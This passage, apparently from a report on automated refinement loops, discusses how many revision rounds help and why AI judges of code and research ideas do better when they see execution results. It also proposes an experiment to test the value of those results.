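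The number of rounds alone is a poor guide to when to stop. Most of the human-rated improvement in the GPT-3.5 essays came from the first revision, and in Lumer and colleagues' search, the two longest prompts came last and scored lower than the winning prompt. The shopping programs, however, kept improving for much longer. A limit of two or three rounds is sensible when there is no outside assessment, but a search that has one can continue as long as measured quality rises.

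Wahi's examples suggest why a judge should see what happens when a program runs. A judge that read one program's code gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness, although the program kept reserving memory without releasing it and would eventually crash. An expert gave it 1. A test under sustained load would have shown the fault without any judgment of style. Similarly, in the execution study of research ideas, readers' ratings of the proposals poorly predicted the finished projects' scores.

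The shopping judges read records of what each program did, and the paper-revision system ran real experiments. But all three scorers in the shopping study had those records, so the study does not isolate the effect of having them. A direct test would run the same search twice with the same judge. In one run the judge would see only each candidate's text, and in the other it would also see the results of running the candidate. The test would then compare the final candidates using an assessment that neither search had used.
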